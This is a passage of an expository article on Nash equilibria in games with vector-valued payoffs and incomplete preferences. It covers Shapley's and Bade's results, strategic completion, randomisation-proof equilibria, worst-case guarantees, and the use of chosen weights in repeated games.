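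A curved set may have no such hyperplane, which is why no positive weights select (1, 0) on the quarter disc. Shapley therefore extends the weak half of the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies and warns that the strong half becomes more complex.

### Beyond zero-sum games

Shapley also extends the result to games that are not zero-sum, in which the two players' payoff vectors need not have the same components, though he thought the case for this kind of solution was weaker there. The players can also have different ordering cones. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) states the general version for convex strategy sets, in which the weak equilibria are the ordinary equilibria of the games obtained by weighting each player's payoffs with a vector from the dual of that player's cone.

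Preferences don't have to come from weights. In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade (2005) proves that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly the equilibria of its completions. A completion gives each player a complete preference that keeps all their original strict preferences and indifferences.

Every equilibrium of a completion is an equilibrium of the original game, because any improvement in the original game is also an improvement in the completion. Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of some completion. To construct it, we rank the equilibrium outcome, in each player's preferences, above every outcome the player had left uncompared with it. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would require the player to have already ranked one of those outcomes at least as high as the equilibrium outcome. Szpilrajn's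 theorem, which extends a partial order to a complete one, then settles the remaining comparisons. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) extends Bade's result to preferences that are not transitive.

Bade shows that when the players' utilities are concave, the only completions we need are weighted sums of those utilities. Bade's examples are firms that want both high profits and high sales.

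#### An equilibrium that weights miss

Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, describe two such firms, each choosing one of three levels of output. The first firm's medium level is best for it under every weighting, whatever the second firm does. The second firm then faces these options:

| Second firm's output | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4.18 | 2.76 | 2.04 |
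| Revenue | 6 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Smaller of the two gains over output 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.72 |

All three outputs are maximal, so the game has three equilibria. But no weighted sum of profit and revenue selects output 2. Output 2 beats output 1 only if revenue has at least 3.55 times the weight of profit, and it beats output 3 only if revenue has at most 0.65 times the weight of profit.

Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues find the missing equilibrium with a different value function. They take the outcome from output 2 as a reference and value each outcome by the smaller of its gains over it in profit and revenue. Output 2 scores 0 and the other outputs score less, so it is the best choice. This is the earlier test for weak maximality, applied to each player in turn. The firm then judges an output by its profit when costs are above the reference level, and by its revenue when they are below.

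They call the general method **strategic completion**. Unlike Bade's completions, their value functions only have to respect a player's preferences between outcomes that the player could reach by changing their own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. The method doesn't require convexity, and it finds every weak equilibrium when used with functions like the one above.

However, the reference outcome that makes this work is the equilibrium's own outcome. In a small game, trying every reference outcome is no easier than testing every combination of choices directly. The method helps more when the strategy sets are too large to list, because each reference outcome gives an ordinary game we can solve by standard methods.

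#### Randomisation-proof equilibrium

The second firm might also toss a coin between outputs 1 and 3. Its expected profit would be 3.11 and its expected revenue 6.75, both higher than with output 2. Allowing mixed strategies never eliminates a pure-strategy equilibrium when preferences are complete, but it can when they are incomplete, for the same reason that lotteries can remove options from a single decision-maker's list.

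Evren calls a combination of pure strategies a **randomisation-proof equilibrium** if no player strictly prefers a mixed strategy to their own choice, given what the others do. For players with unanimous strict preferences, these are exactly the pure equilibria we get by giving each player one utility function from the convex set representing their preferences. In the example, the equilibria with outputs 1 and 3 are randomisation-proof, but the one with output 2 is not.

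If each player can choose any point of a convex set and each of their utilities is concave in their own choice, every pure equilibrium is randomisation-proof. If a player could gain by randomising, they would do at least as well on every utility by choosing the average of the randomised actions.

As with a single decision-maker, the coin toss counts against output 2 only if the firm is able to randomise.

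### Are there too many equilibria?

In the road game, the weak notion permits every pair of strategies, so it predicts nothing. Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, report that Shapley's theorem usually produces too many candidates, and that Bade also found the equilibrium sets can be large. This happens because a player who can't compare most outcomes prefers few deviations. The sets are also hard to compute. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) notes that the traditional methods generally fail because they have infinitely many weightings to try, and instead describes the equilibria as solutions of a single vector optimisation problem.

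Switching to the strict notion doesn't help much in the road game, since it removes only the pairs in which at least one player's move is certain. Rigby expected the two notions to differ mainly at the boundary of the equilibrium set, though he knew of exceptions.

The difference is much larger in the following game. Two people each decide whether to give up 1 so that the other receives 3, and each treats what they give up and what they receive as separate utilities. Neither can affect what they receive, so neither can raise both of their own utilities by changing strategy, and every pair of strategies is a weak equilibrium. The only strong equilibrium is the one in which neither gives. This problem of the constant utility is common in games because payoffs often have components that a player can't influence.

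For the other cases, Rigby replies that the payoffs are vectors because the modeller has failed to answer a question about relative values, and so shouldn't expect a single solution. With two components, each player has one unknown relative weight, so the equilibria form a two-parameter family. The equilibrium set can still rule out some strategies and show which questions about the weights matter. Rigby thought the theory would have helped his group in this way.

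In the road game the set of weak equilibria rules out nothing, but even rough limits on the weights would shrink it. If neither player gives one component more than twice the weight of the other, then a and b are between ⅓ and ⅔, so p and q are too, and the weak equilibria fill only the middle ninth of the square.

Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen also use limits on the weights in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* (2015). They object that a player who hasn't ranked their equilibrium strategy against the alternatives has no clear incentive to stick to it. Players who mix strategies in an ordinary equilibrium have a similar problem, since they are indifferent among those strategies, but indecision makes it more common. Kokkala and colleagues propose keeping every strategy that is consistent with common knowledge that nobody plays a dominated one. More information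 about preferences never adds strategies to this list. The list is a more cautious prediction than equilibrium, and it rules out nothing in the road game.

#### Guarantees against the worst case

In an ordinary zero-sum game, each player can pick their half of any equilibrium without knowing which one the other has in mind. Hamel and Löhne show that this fails with vector payoffs. Their example, adapted from one by Corley, lists the losses of the row player, who wants them to be low:

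| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Top against left is a strong equilibrium. So is the pair in which Row plays top a quarter of the time and Column plays left three quarters of the time. But if Row always plays top and Column plays left three quarters of the time, the pair is not a strong equilibrium, because Row's expected loss is (¾, 0) and Column can raise it to (1, 0) by always playing left.

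An equilibrium strategy may also protect a player poorly. Bottom against left is a strong equilibrium too, but if Row plays bottom, the loss can be (0, 1), (1, 0) or any mixture of them, while with top it is never more than (1, 0). Hamel and Löhne compare strategies by the set of all losses that the opponent could inflict, together with every loss below one of these. They reject a strategy if another one has a strictly smaller set. They prove that every zero-sum matrix game with vector payoffs has a strong equilibrium in which both strategies pass this test.

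This gives each player a reason for their choice that doesn't depend on guessing what the other will do. But it may not narrow the options much. In the road game, the test rules out only Row's two pure strategies, because Column can answer either of them with the clear road and suffer nothing.

#### Factions and chosen weights

The objection has less force when each player is an organisation. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* interprets the components of a player's payoff in terms of an organisation and relates Shapley's equilibrium to bargaining among its internal factions. If a political party changes its policy only when every faction gains, like the committee that needs every member's vote, all the weak equilibria are stable. There are then several equilibria because the parties find it hard to change policy, and the history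 of the game may determine which one they are in.

Weights can also help a player reach a particular equilibrium. In the road game, suppose Row gives delay 80% of the weight, while Column weights the components equally. If Row acts on its true weights, Column mostly avoids the north road and the equilibrium payoff is (0.1, 0.4), which Row values at 0.8·0.1 + 0.2·0.4 = 0.16. If Row instead plays as though it weighted the components equally, and Column responds to that, the payoff is (0.25, 0.25), which Row values at 0.25.

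Asadollahi and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea for repeated games. It tries a weighting for a block of rounds, learns which actions do well under it, and scores the results by the player's true weights. In a test game with two equilibria, play converged to the player's preferred equilibrium about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% with fixed weights. The method relies on an opponent who adapts to what happens. Asadollahi and colleagues don't expect changing the weights to improve the worst case against an opponent who deliberately cancels any advantage.
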